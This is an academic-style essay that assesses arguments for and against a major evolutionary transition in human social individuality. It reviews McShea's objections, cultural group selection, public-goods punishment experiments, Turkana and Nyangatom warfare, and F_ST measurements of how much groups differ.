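To have offspring, a society must first be a distinct thing that an observer can tell apart from its neighbours. Bodies and beehives clearly meet this condition, but in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, McShea (2023) questions whether human societies do. He compares them with the first complex cells, the first bodies, and colonies of insects and sea animals, and asks whether human societies fit the same pattern.

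McShea's position is milder than the summary by Carmel and colleagues suggests. He takes no strong stand on whether societies have become individuals. He thinks either that they have not moved far in that direction, and probably won't because selection on them is weak, or that they have become individuals by such a different route that biologists may need another name for it. He also says his reasons apply equally to genetic and cultural inheritance, so Waring and Wood cannot answer him just by pointing to culture.

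McShea considers a group an individual to the extent that natural selection has acted on it directly. Biologists can rarely measure past selection, so he looks for features that such selection tends to produce. A starfish has many of these features, while *Volvox*, a green alga with only two types of cell, has few.

### Where one society ends and another begins

McShea defines an entity as a set of elements with strong connections to one another and weaker connections to anything outside. Chocolates in a box are separate entities until they melt and run together. In some fungi, the walls between cells break down and the fluid inside flows freely. McShea does not count such a fungus as multicellular.

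Organelles sit inside cells and cells inside organs, often with a membrane around each, whereas human groups overlap. Families spread across several villages, and trade associations and religions cross national borders. One person can belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members. Armies have ranks, but sergeants are not parts of a captain the way cells are parts of a liver.

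Overlap matters because selection needs separate things to act on. McShea notes that division of labour tends not to arise in colonies of marine invertebrates when the members are highly connected.

Carmel finds that connectivity within polities has risen quickly in the last few centuries, but McShea's definition also requires separation from the outside. If people once had 80 contacts inside their country and 20 outside, and now have 800 and 200, their country is ten times better connected but no more separate from the rest of the world.

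McShea's examples are more convincing for clubs and professions than for states. Most people are citizens of only one country, which taxes them and may conscript them. To settle the matter, he suggests mapping who interacts with whom, deciding how much weight to give each kind of contact, and measuring how clearly groups stand out. Researchers would then compare the results with similar maps for cells in bodies and for single-celled organisms. He expects surprises. Nation states, he says, might be less distinct than people imagine and families more distinct, or the reverse.

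### Persisting, growing and reproducing

McShea's next reason depends on a distinction that the biologist Leigh Van Valen drew between three modes of selection.

In the persistence mode, one thing outlasts others. A single-celled organism that can seal itself in a cyst may survive a drought that kills its competitors. In the growth mode, one thing gets bigger at the expense of others, as when one aspen clone spreads across a hillside faster than another. In the reproductive mode, which is what people usually mean by natural selection, some individuals leave more surviving offspring than others, and their descendants take over.

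All three modes operate in every organism, but McShea credits only the reproductive mode with building complex adaptations, such as a circulatory system, because reproduction tests many variants at once. If one change in a thousand is an improvement, a population that produces 100,000 offspring, each with one new change, gets about 100 improvements in a single generation, and sex can bring improvements from different parents together. A thing that has no offspring and changes once a year would take a thousand years, on average, to get its first improvement. Growth is only somewhat better, because a useful mutation in one stem of an aspen clone spreads no faster than that stem can grow.

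Human societies sometimes reproduce. Some split, and Western states founded many colonies over the past few hundred years. But McShea thinks that most societies probably leave no daughter societies, and that successful ones mainly expand. Pinker similarly argues that Rome grew without making copies of itself. McShea concludes that selection among societies has been too slow and too weak to turn them into highly integrated individuals.

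Societies can overcome this slowness by planning and by copying one another. Villages, for example, design rules for sharing water and copy those that work from one another. But neither planning nor copying makes a village an individual in McShea's sense, because planning replaces selection, and copying spreads the rule without producing new villages.

To test this reason, researchers would need figures on how often societies reproduce, grow and survive, and the same figures for organisms that went through a transition. They would first have to agree on what counts as reproduction, which is not easy. For example, when the Soviet Union became fifteen countries, it could be described as having had fifteen offspring or as having died.

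### Specialists who can change jobs

Human societies have no breeding caste, which matters to McShea for a different reason than it did to Carmel. He relies on a model by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson, in which specialized breeders make other kinds of specialization possible.

Suppose a tenth of a colony's members are defective, and a new colony starts from a random group of twenty. The chance that none of the twenty is defective is about 12 per cent. If the new colony starts from a single member, the chance that this member is not defective is 90 per cent. Colonies can therefore protect their offspring by keeping a few dedicated breeders, each able to produce a whole new colony. The other members no longer need to be able to found a colony, so they can specialize in other tasks.

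Simpson found, across a sample of thousands of social or colonial groups, that those with specialized breeders tend to have more division of labour. Corals, for example, have no specialized breeders and almost no division of labour. Bryozoans, which are small colonial sea animals, have specialized breeders and also separate types of member for feeding and defence.

In humans, by contrast, women can do most other kinds of work while bearing and raising children, and men in many societies also put considerable effort into raising them. Almost any small group of people picked at random could found a new society. Yet humans have thousands of occupations, so they are an exception to Simpson's pattern, probably because people learn their jobs, whereas a bryozoan has to grow a body suited to its task.

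McShea's other point about specialization concerns commitment to a role. In the most integrated animal colonies, members take on a role early, keep it for life, and often have a body that suits nothing else. In less integrated colonies, members change roles as they age or have no special roles. Humans are less committed to their roles than liver cells, which never become nerve cells. Firefighters occasionally become pianists, and administrators seem to move easily between very different jobs. Some human work does favour certain bodies, as with jockeys and basketball players, and changing profession gets harder with age. But individual hunter-gatherers often seem able to do nearly everything their society needs.

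McShea grants that flexible specialization may be better than the permanent kind, and claims only that it does not fit the pattern of other transitions. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure how specialized people are and how long they stay specialized.

### Parts that people have kept

Cells lost some of their own parts as they evolved to form bodies, a loss McShea calls a complexity drain. The single-celled organism *Pedinella* has to feed, move and reproduce by itself, and it has two kinds of flagellum (a whip-like structure), tentacles and several other kinds of internal part. A skin cell mostly has to hold on to its neighbours and shield the body, because blood brings its food and other cells handle reproduction. Some blood cells have no large internal parts. The sieve cells that carry sap in plants have hardly any, and depend on companion cells beside them. The drain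 also happened at other levels. Mitochondria lost many of their genes, and some worker insects lack ovaries.

Human anatomy has not changed so dramatically. Human brains probably shrank over the past few thousand years, and some researchers think that humans domesticated themselves, which might have led them to lose some brain structures. McShea finds this evidence inconclusive. He adds that people can still physically survive alone in the wild, while as far as anyone knows, none of their cells can.

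This reason is a bigger problem for Wilson than for Carmel. If bands became the equivalent of bodies long before farming, natural selection had plenty of time to remove parts that people no longer needed, whereas the 12,000 years that Carmel studies amount to fewer than 500 generations. A cultural transition might instead remove skills, and McShea expects a drain to affect behaviour as well as anatomy. Most city dwellers cannot track an animal or make a stone tool, but they can read and drive, so it is unclear whether they have fewer skills overall. McShea proposes counting parts and comparing the counts between human societies and between hominid species.

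McShea calls his judgements "impressionistic" and accepts that this is a reasonable complaint. He also suggests applying his four reasons to the transitions that biologists accept, including the origin of the complex cell. If the reasons also counted against some of those transitions, they would be a weaker case against human societies.

### Why reproduction may be decisive

Nejad Kourki relies mainly on the point about reproduction. In his view, the theory of transitions in individuality explains how a new kind of thing comes to accumulate its own adaptations. It does so by showing how groups become members of a population in which groups reproduce by themselves and selection favours some over others. If societies do not typically reproduce, they are not members of such a population, and the theory cannot explain how they are organized.

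He grants that growth and reproduction sometimes go together. When a clonal plant spreads, it can also produce more seeds. But a society that doubles its population or territory does not usually found twice as many new societies, so its growth contributes much less to adaptation.

This separates people's dependence on their society from the society's reproduction, which Carmel's criteria bring together. People may become unable to live without their society even though it has no offspring. If a country's citizens could not last a month without its power grid, they would be highly interdependent, but the country would be no closer to reproducing.

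Nejad Kourki rejects the reply that a group needs only to be cohesive to count as an individual, because the looser theory would no longer explain where a group's adaptations came from and could not distinguish a new individual from an ordinary complex institution. This dispute is partly about a definition. But supporters who drop reproduction as a requirement also lose the theory's explanation of how adaptations build up, and need another one.

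Nejad Kourki thinks the same argument counts against cultural group selection. That goes too far, because practices can spread by copying without any group reproducing. But his argument does show that evidence for cultural group selection is not enough to establish a transition in individuality.

He would keep the broader framework of major transitions if researchers adapt it to human history. Societies without offspring may still have something like an interest in growing, and models of how people's interests come to align may help explain how societies hold together. He mentions two other possible explanations that have no obvious counterpart in cells. Peter Turchin argues that military technologies such as chariots and firearms drove the growth of large societies. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow describe "schismogenesis", in which people deliberately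 reject their neighbours' customs to set themselves apart.

### Bands and language groups

Even if some human groups reproduce, it may be hard to say which groups are competing. Nejad Kourki takes this argument from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's 2024 paper *Cultural Evolution, Niche Construction and Ecological Inheritance*.

Sterelny considers two candidates among foragers. One is the band, a few dozen people who live together. Its members cooperate every day, but people and families often move between bands, so neighbouring bands differ too little for selection between them to have much effect. The other is the whole population that shares a language and customs. These populations do differ from one another, but they don't act as units.

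He also thinks that selection between forager groups would have been slow, because each community met few others that it could compete with and communities lasted a long time. Yet people adapted quickly to new places. As Sterelny (2023) notes in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, people seem to have occupied most or all of Sahul, the landmass that joined Australia and New Guinea, within a few thousand years of arriving. If a community split once a century, three thousand years would allow only thirty rounds of splitting.

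The process would be faster if population growth and immigration counted as success. Sterelny replies that they are growth, not reproduction, since "large trees are not thereby fitter for having more cells."

He also objects to the idea of selection on the cultural traits of individuals. People learn from many others and from their own experience, so a learner's skill often has no clear parent. This is less of a problem for selection between groups. If children learn from everyone in a closed community, the community can be the parent, and its knowledge can pass to any new community that splits off from it. But this does not apply to bands whose members come and go, because they are not closed.

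Settled villages have firmer boundaries, and Nejad Kourki accepts that Sterelny's argument is weaker there. He adds that objects and ideas travelled long distances even between the earliest permanent settlements.

Neither writer denies that people adapt to their surroundings through culture. Sterelny's alternative explanation is that people change their environment, pass the changed environment on to their children, and learn from it as well as from each other. In *Cultural Selection* (2024), the philosopher Tim Lewens likewise argues that cultural adaptation can be explained without cultural selection, though he allows that selection could be part of a mixed explanation.

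### From societies to bundles of traditions

Some supporters of a human transition agree that societies lack a reproductive division of labour, and look for the new individual elsewhere. In *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, Davison and Michod (2023) suggest that the new individual may be a group of traditions. Michod helped to develop the theory of transitions in individuality.

Davison and Michod's main example is how early humans got meat from large animals. Someone had to find suitable stone, make tools, obtain a carcass and cut it up. Each was a tradition that people learned from others, and most were of little use alone. Davison and Michod compare this with chimpanzees that break open a termite mound with a strong tool and then fish out the termites with a finer one. Chimpanzees sometimes combine these two traditions, but each tradition can survive without the other.

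In this account, a tradition's fitness depends on how long it persists and how readily people pass it on. If nobody butchered animals, people would have less reason to keep making butchering tools, so the success of toolmaking depends on the whole bundle of traditions it belongs to. Davison and Michod compare this to the way a specialized cell depends on its body.

Nejad Kourki objects that traditions are more like traits than like individuals. A lion's claws and hunting instinct are also of little use without each other, but they are features of the lion and do not form a second organism. Davison and Michod could answer that traditions are more like genes. Biologists accept that independently replicating molecules joined to form genomes, and those molecules were not traits of a larger creature.

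If traditions are like genes, though, a bundle of traditions has to stay together as a genome does. Davison and Michod acknowledge that the boundaries of modern bundles, such as religions, are hard to find and that nothing seems to limit their size. They compare modern bundles in this respect to the loose clumps that normally single-celled algae form under stress.

They also argue that humans imitate one another so accurately that whole bundles pass faithfully from person to person. Sterelny denies that cumulative culture generally needs such accurate copying. Stones vary too much for anyone to make a handaxe by following a fixed recipe, so a learner has to develop a skill that works on stones she has never seen. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because selection can work with inheritance that is only roughly accurate.

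Sterelny makes a more damaging observation, that people can easily reuse a technique from one activity in another. Once they can make cord for snares, they can use it for nets, bows and fitted clothes. The bindings on a Papuan stone adze may have first been developed for boats or nets. Sterelny says the genetic changes behind complex adaptations are much harder to reuse. If cord-making can thrive after people give up snares, its success does not depend on the success of the snare-hunting bundle.

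Moving individuality to traditions also replaces the original question, which was whether people are becoming parts of a larger individual. A successful bundle of hunting traditions would not make anyone a part of anything. At the end of their argument, Davison and Michod do propose a "bio-cultural" individual made up of traditions and the humans who practise them. But the difficulty about reproduction then returns, because they find nothing among early humans like the division between breeders and non-breeders in an insect colony. They also leave the boundaries of the new individual for others to work out.

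### The social protocell

Davison, Andersson and colleagues answer the objection more directly in *Did human culture emerge in a cultural Evolutionary Transition in Individuality?* They defend the social protocell hypothesis, which compares early human communities to the first cells.

On one account of how cells began, replicating RNA molecules became trapped inside a fatty membrane. As the membrane grew, it became unstable and split, and each half kept a similar mixture of molecules. The mixtures could then compete as wholes, before anything had evolved to make the molecules cooperate.

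Davison and colleagues think that communities of early humans did the same for traditions. Traditions spread easily within a community but rarely between communities. When a community grew too large to manage its quarrels, it split into two roughly equal halves that kept much the same traditions. Communities therefore already had boundaries, offspring and inheritance. About 2.5 million years ago, hunting and butchering large animals began to give a big advantage to communities whose traditions worked well together. Selection then favoured more integrated sets of traditions, producing a new cultural individual that Davison and colleagues call a sociont.

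Nejad Kourki sees no obvious reason to think that socionts reproduce. But a community can split in two and pass on its traditions, which is a reason to think they do. A bacterium also has only two daughters each time it divides, so the important factors are how many communities there were and how often they split. At one split per century, two million years would allow 20,000 rounds of splitting, compared with 120 in the 12,000 years since farming began. Slow reproduction is therefore a much weaker objection to this hypothesis than to Carmel's. McShea calls an earlier version of the proposal intriguing and says that nothing in his argument contradicts it.

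Nejad Kourki also asks how large a sociont is, which is harder to answer. Andersson and Czárán (2023) say in *The transition from animal to human culture* that it has the same social limits as a human community but is not identical to one. If the community is a band, people and ideas move out of it, and if it is a language group, it does not act as a unit. Davison and colleagues could reply that they mean something in between, like a chimpanzee community, whose members separate and regroup but seldom mix with neighbours. Chimpanzees cannot move freely between communities, and those that do move tend not to bring their old traditions.

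How far this holds for early humans is uncertain. Davison and colleagues use chimpanzees and bonobos as stand-ins, and they describe community splits as rare and little studied. They do have some archaeological evidence. Stone for making tools seems to have moved mainly within small social groups until about 50,000 years ago, and butchery marks at two ancient sites show lasting local habits with no obvious practical purpose. On the other side, Davison and Michod report that several species may have made the same early stone tools, and that knowledge of how to make them may have passed between groups and even between species. If it did, the boundaries were leaky at just the time when the hypothesis needs them. (Another possibility is that many individuals worked out the simple tools largely for themselves.)

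The protocell hypothesis therefore has an answer to the objection about reproduction, though it still lacks good evidence that early communities were closed enough. But the answer applies to a different kind of individual. In Davison and colleagues' account, people remain separate individuals rather than parts of the sociont, and the two depend on each other. This relationship is more like a partnership between two species than like the one between cells and a body, and it would not require people to give up any of their own reproduction.

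The hypothesis is also about small communities whose members all dealt with each other face to face. Davison and colleagues think larger social units arose only within the last 100,000 years or so. Even if the first human communities were socionts, Carmel would still have to show that cities and nations, which are much larger and more open, have offspring that inherit their traits.

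## What experiments and warfare show about sacrifice for the group

If selection between groups shaped human nature as strongly as Wilson thinks, people should sometimes sacrifice more for their group than they get back through relatives, returned favours or a better reputation. Economists have looked for such sacrifices in laboratory games, and anthropologists in war.

Evidence about what moves people to sacrifice for their group today leaves open how they came to be that way. A generous motive can originate in private advantage. A father who sits up all night with a sick child is thinking about the child, yet fathers probably came to care because caring helped their genes to spread. The reverse is also possible. A soldier may fight only for his wages, in an army whose wage system spread because states that had it defeated states that didn't. Even a good account of the origin may leave open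 whether selection acted mainly on individuals or on groups.

### Paying to punish strangers

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from public goods games, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. Fehr and Gächter used these games to study punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), and in 2002 they published the experiment that started most of the argument. *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook illustration from Macmillan, shows the design. Four players each received 20 units of money per round and could contribute any number of them. The experimenters multiplied the total and divided it equally among the four. In one condition, a player could also give up one unit to remove three from someone who had contributed little.

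Suppose the multiplier is 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 units. If one player keeps her 20, she ends with 44 and the others with 24. To leave her worse off than if she had contributed, the other three have to spend at least five units between them on punishing her, which takes away 15 and leaves her with 29.

Players had no material reason to spend units on punishing others. They played six rounds with punishment and six without, the groups changed after every round, and players knew they would never meet anyone twice. Elster (2005) points out that if Ann punishes Ben and Ben contributes more next time, the benefit goes to Ben's next group, which doesn't include Ann. In several experiments of this kind, even the experimenters could not tell who had made which choice. Players punished anyway, apparently out of anger. Contributions rose from round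 to round when players could punish and fell when they could not.

*The nature of human altruism* (2003) argues from experiments like this one that gene-based theories of evolution cannot explain important patterns of human altruism, and that any explanation must include cultural evolution. It also notes that in the right conditions, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate.

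In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, people in all 15 populations paid to punish unequal behaviour to some extent, but how much they punished differed substantially. The populations that punished more were also more altruistic. The effect of punishment on cooperation can vary even within one region. In *Norms of Punishment*, Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto (2014) compared students with the general population of the same area. The students cooperated less when punishment was not possible, but the option to punish raised cooperation only among them, bringing it above the general population's level.

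Differences like these suggest that people learn when to punish, as theories of cultural evolution would predict, but they don't show whether the local customs spread through competition between groups. People can also build up such customs by passing on advice. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) ran series of groups of ten undergraduates, with each group representing one generation. Punishment worked better when more players joined in. Each group passed on its experience through written advice or members who returned for the next round, and over the generations the groups came to coordinate their punishment.

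It is also unclear whether punishers want to help anyone. If they did, the people who contribute most should punish most, but *Punishment*, a review, cites a one-shot public goods game in which free-riders punished just as much as cooperators. Someone who spends one unit to take three from another player ends up two units better off relative to that player, so a purely competitive person might punish too. People also punish a good deal when experimenters delay the punishment until all interaction is over, which suggests that reforming the offender isn't their only aim. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, a January 2026 paper that used a set of games to separate these motives, calls the question "still hotly contested".

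### Players who may misunderstand the game

Ordinary contributions may not show altruism either. In the example above, a player gets back only 0.4 units for each unit she contributes, but a beginner might not realize this. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe a way to measure how much of the giving comes from confusion. The experimenters tell players that they are putting virtual coins into a black box with uncertain returns, when the players are actually in a public goods game with one another. Players in this version can't be giving out of generosity, because they don't know that anyone else could benefit.

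In the first comparison of this kind, published by Burton-Chellew and West in 2013, people contributed about as much when they didn't know they were helping others as they did in the normal game. When the experimenters made it clearer how contributions helped the other players, people contributed less. In versions where giving everything would have earned a player the most, people still held some money back. Altruism doesn't predict these results, but they are all consistent with players being confused about the game.

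Defenders of altruism instead think contributions usually fall over time because many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop when others let them down. In experiments designed to detect this, more than half of participants behave that way. In cooperation games, only about a third typically act as if they cared solely about their own money. But when experimenters made the consequences of cooperating clearer, conditional cooperation disappeared.

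If players are instead learning that contributions lose them money, they should learn faster when their earnings depend more on their own choices and less on everyone else's. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found this pattern across 237 published games. They concluded that people in general "learn to help themselves" rather than try to benefit others.

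In most of these games, players see both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned, so they could be reacting to either. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and found that learning from one's own earnings mattered more than responding to others' contributions. The black box also has a weakness, because participants unwittingly affect what the others learn. Burton-Chellew and West (2022) tested a way round this.

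All this weakens the claim that contributions prove altruism, but it matters less for punishment. A player who pays one unit to reduce a stranger's earnings by three can hardly be confused about losing that one unit, so punishment is better evidence that people knowingly accept a personal loss, whatever they hope to achieve by it.

### Generosity as a bet on meeting again

Even a deliberate gift to a stranger may come from a disposition that evolved through reciprocity. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a place she does not plan to visit again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that such behaviour is puzzling only if we assume people can know a meeting is their last. Nobody can be certain of that while both people are alive, especially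 in a small population that travels on foot.

The two possible mistakes also lead to losses of different sizes. Suppose that the helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3, and that partners who meet again meet ten times in all. Someone who mistakes a single meeting for the start of a relationship loses 1 by helping. The opposite mistake gains 3 from a willing partner but gives up a partnership worth 20, a net loss of 17. If there is a 16 per cent chance that a meeting that looks like the only one is really the first of ten, helping a willing partner yields about 1.9 more on average than refusing (0.16 × 17 − 0.84 × 1).

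Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The agents met in pairs, some once and some repeatedly, and received a good but imperfect cue about whether they would meet again. An agent could either reciprocate or never help. In one set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the cue. Their chance of cooperating when they believed they would not meet the partner again started close to zero and could evolve.

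With the numbers above, agents evolved to cooperate 96 per cent of the time when they held that belief. The rate was 87 per cent when repeated meetings averaged only five rounds. It was still 47 per cent when repeated meetings averaged ten rounds and a better cue reduced the chance of error to 7 per cent.

In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before concluding that a meeting would not be repeated could evolve. They came to need so much that they cooperated in about 60 per cent of single meetings and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. The general result also held when agents sometimes defected by accident and their partners never forgave them.

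People could therefore be sincerely generous to strangers without any selection between groups. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016) object, in the words of their title, that *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*. That is a fair objection to some models, but it doesn't seem to apply to this one, because an agent can help even when it believes it will get nothing back.

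A more serious limitation is that the simulations show only that generosity can evolve this way. The agents chose between two strategies. *Super-Additive Cooperation* allows many more, and finds repeated interaction much less reliable as a route to cooperation. The agents also met in pairs and could not pay to punish anyone, whereas the results that are hardest to explain come from groups whose members do pay to punish. Delton and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to people's belief that nobody is watching them.

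Pinker extends the argument to punishment in his essay for Edge. He argues that experimenters can promise players anonymity, but human intuitions developed in a world where nobody could guarantee it. He adds that people in these games cooperate and punish more when their reputations are at stake. This account is plausible but hard to refute with laboratory games. However carefully experimenters hide players from one another, any remaining generosity could come from intuitions that don't adjust to the promise of anonymity.

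### Punishment in small societies

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that the results from experiments do not carry over to life outside the laboratory. He accepted that people cooperate more in the experiments when individuals make sacrifices to punish others, but he found little sign in anthropologists' reports, or in the history of shared pastures and fisheries, that communities depend on such punishment. People mostly use methods that require little sacrifice, such as gossip, ridicule and shunning, or they organize so that nobody has to bear the burden alone.

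The Turkana of East Africa, nomadic herders with an egalitarian society and no central government, are an important test of this. Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, studied how the Turkana get men to fight. According to the paper's *Supporting Information*, Mathew did nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010. She worked with herders in a town near the ethnic border because the risk of raids was too high in the surrounding settlements.

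Mathew and Boyd report that a Turkana raiding party contains several hundred warriors, who are not kin and do not deal with one another from day to day. The warriors run a substantial risk of death, and the benefits are collective. Some men desert or act like cowards, and the community punishes them with fines and collective beatings. The rules of war also favour the Turkana as a whole, about half a million people, at the expense of smaller groups within the population. Mathew and Boyd suggest that cooperation on this scale could have a deep evolutionary history.

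Whether the Turkana evidence contradicts Guala depends on how much people lose by punishing. When many people join in a beating, each probably loses little, and may lose more by staying out. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, described imaginary cases to Turkana participants. The participants wanted to punish both people who had failed to punish others and people who had punished irresponsibly. A man might therefore join in to protect his own standing, although answers about imaginary cases don't show how often anyone loses standing in practice.

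So private returns might explain why a Turkana man obeys and enforces the rules, but not why the rules protect half a million people, since punishment could just as well support rules that favoured his own neighbourhood. The wider rules could have come from competition with other peoples or from agreement among the Turkana. We can't tell which from a study of one people, because it doesn't compare groups that had different rules. We also can't infer what early humans did from the customs of present-day herders alone.

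Larger societies can pay people to punish, as Pinker points out, but the form of payment matters. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* describes an experiment with 950 people. One player had $20 and could keep it all or split it equally with another. In most conditions, a third player could take $5 or $10 from the first, and in some of these the third player received a bonus for doing so, which the first player knew about. Paying the punisher undermined cooperation, perhaps because people take a fine less seriously as a moral judgement from someone who profits by it. Paying a police officer a fixed salary might not have this effect.

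### What warriors gain

Some anthropologists doubt that warriors are making a sacrifice. Glowacki and Wrangham (2013), in *The Role of Rewards in Motivating Participation in Simple Warfare*, examined ten hunter-gatherer and ten farming societies, all small-scale. They counted the kinds of reward for warriors that ethnographers mentioned, such as livestock, a special title or a better marriage. The Semai of Malaysia had none, and the Kalinga of the Philippines had the most, with eight. Increased status was the most common reward, found in 14 societies. Annual deaths from war ranged from none among the Semai to 1,000 per 100,000 people among the Piegan of North America. Societies with more kinds of reward tended to have more deaths, with a rank correlation of 0.63.

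Glowacki and Wrangham take this as preliminary support for the idea that men accept more danger where they can gain more. The support is fairly weak. Among the farming societies alone, the correlation was only 0.09. They acknowledge that the number of kinds of reward is not a good measure of the rewards' value. The death rates also include the victims of raids, so they don't measure the risk to attackers. And frequent fighting may lead societies to invent more ways to honour fighters.

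In the same ethnographies, Glowacki and Wrangham found no mention of overt self-sacrifice outside militarized societies such as the Cheyenne and Comanche, and even there it was exceptional. They also found that specific penalties for staying home were very rare. Most Modoc men in California usually turned down invitations to join a war party, and some Dugum Dani men in New Guinea never went to battle. In East Africa, when about 150 young Daasanach planned a war, the other age groups beat them with sticks until they gave it up.

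The Nyangatom, who live along the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan, belong to the same cultural cluster as the Turkana but have no explicit sanctions for cowardice or desertion. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham asked whether raiding brings Nyangatom men more wives and children. The groom's side gives more than 30 cattle, and sometimes as many as 100, for a marriage, so stolen cattle could help a raider marry. But a young raider usually has to give the animals he captures to older relatives, and he may wait years to claim any in return.

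The results fit this delay. Among 91 younger men, those who went on more raids over three years had no more wives or children than the others. Among 29 elders, the 11 whom other old men named as prolific raiders in their youth had more wives and children than the rest. However, the comparison among elders leaves out any raiders who died young. Old men may also be more likely to remember a rich man with several wives as a great raider.

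Other societies do not all follow this pattern. Glowacki and Wrangham cite research finding that Yanomamo men who had taken part in killing an enemy had more children than other men, while the most zealous warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador had fewer. Waorani men may have gained in other ways. Interviews about past raids, described in the University of Utah's *War and marriage*, suggest that men chose to raid with people who could help them find marriage partners. *Formation of raiding parties for intergroup violence*, a three-year study of the Nyangatom, found that raids also depended on the presence of particular leaders, who had more friends than other men but drew followers from the whole population.

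If warriors gain on average, group selection isn't needed to explain their courage. But a link between raiding and having more wives doesn't show what a young man is thinking when he sets out, or why his society honours raiders. Glowacki and Wrangham don't address where these honours came from, and they accept that rewards could operate alongside group selection and punishment. The custom of rewarding warriors might have spread because societies that had it defeated their neighbours.

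### Armies and coercion

Pinker cites the Turkana as evidence for his own side. In his essay for Edge, he argues that if men must be shamed and beaten to stay in a dangerous fight, they have no instinct to die for their group. He thinks the history of states supports this even more clearly. Until the sixteenth century, European states tended to fill their armies with criminals and mercenaries, and Islamic states often used military slaves. Later governments had the bureaucracy to conscript young men and discipline them brutally. Many men volunteered eagerly in the First World War, but Pinker says they usually expected a quick victory and little danger. When they learned otherwise, armies executed deserters and posted soldiers behind the line to shoot anyone who failed to advance.

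He grants that some soldiers give their lives for others. He attributes this to loyalty to a small band of comrades, and quotes the writer William Manchester, who fought as a US Marine in the Second World War and called the men beside him "my family". Since a man who dies for his platoon gains nothing, such loyalty must have benefited, on average, the people in whom it evolved.

Pinker's survey is broad, but it does not measure how many soldiers would have fought without being forced to. An army might shoot deserters even if most of its men were willing to stay, because a few who run can start a panic. Conscription and harsh discipline are therefore evidence against the idea that everyone is ready to die for the group, but they don't show how many people are.

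They also weaken Wilson's argument less than Pinker suggests. In Wilson's account, early humans cooperated partly because they punished anyone who tried to take advantage of the rest. The Turkana, who punish deserters as a community, are quite close to what he describes.

Coercion by rulers is much harder to fit into his account. Pinker notes that the kings and emperors of early states kept large harems, which left many men without wives or families. A worker ant that dies defending her colony protects relatives who will pass on her genes, whereas a conscript who died for such a king was usually defending an unrelated man who had made it harder for him to have children.

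## How much selection between human groups has been measured

Experiments and histories of war show how people behave, but whether competition between groups produced that behavior depends on how strong the competition was. To estimate its strength, researchers need to know how much groups differ from one another compared with how much people differ within them, how often groups disappear or split, and how closely new groups resemble the ones they came from. If any of these is close to zero, selection between groups can do very little, however fiercely the groups fight. The best evidence for these three quantities comes from different parts of the world, so the results are hard to combine.

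### How far groups differ

The usual measure of difference is *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups:

*F*<sub>ST</sub> = *V*<sub>b</sub> / *V*

*F*<sub>ST</sub> is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 when every group has the same mix of people and 1 when all the variation is between groups. Suppose 70 per cent of one village and 30 per cent of another village of the same size accept a norm. The variance between villages is 0.2² = 0.04 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.16. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent, it is 0.04.

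The same calculation gave a relatedness of 0.36 for the two groups of cooperators in the worked example of Price's equation. In large groups, *F*<sub>ST</sub> is roughly equal to relatedness, so by Hamilton's rule, a practice that leaves each follower one unit worse off can spread only if it brings her group more than 1/*F*<sub>ST</sub> units in total. The group has to gain more than about six units if *F*<sub>ST</sub> is 0.16, and more than 200 if it is 0.005.

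Bell, Richerson and McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope* (2009). They calculated *F*<sub>ST</sub> for pairs of neighbours, taking the cultural figures from the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs. Cultural *F*<sub>ST</sub> was about ten times as large as genetic *F*<sub>ST</sub>. By the threshold above, a costly learned practice would need only about a tenth of the group benefit that a genetic trait would need.

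Countries are a poor guide to the societies people lived in for most of human history. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied four herding peoples in northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements on topics such as raiding, crime, family life and helping others. Answers were similar across clans of the same people but differed much more between the four peoples.

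The table lists their results alongside some others. Handley and Mathew report the figures from Muthukrishna and colleagues, who compared the United States and China with other countries. The last column applies the threshold to each value.

| What differs, and between which groups | *F*<sub>ST</sub> | Group benefit needed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, 27 adjacent peoples in one Congolese province | 0.002 at most | 500 or more |
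| Norms, clans or territorial sections within a Kenyan people | 0.002–0.058 | 17–500 |
| Norms, ethnic groups within the same country | 0.01–0.02 | 50–100 |
| Norms, the four Kenyan peoples | 0.087–0.215 | 5–11 |
| Norms, the US or China and other countries | 0.10–0.20 | 5–10 |

These values support the claim that selection between groups has far more cultural than genetic variation to act on. They also vary greatly with which groups are compared. For a norm that disadvantages the people who follow it to spread by selection between two Turkana clans, the group benefit might need to be dozens or hundreds of times the individual loss, compared with perhaps ten times between the Turkana and the Borana.

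The threshold applies only to practices that leave people worse off than neighbours who ignore them, so it does not cover norms that people are better off obeying because violators are punished. A high *F*<sub>ST</sub> also shows only that selection between groups could happen, since two peoples may differ in many customs that have no effect on which of them prospers.

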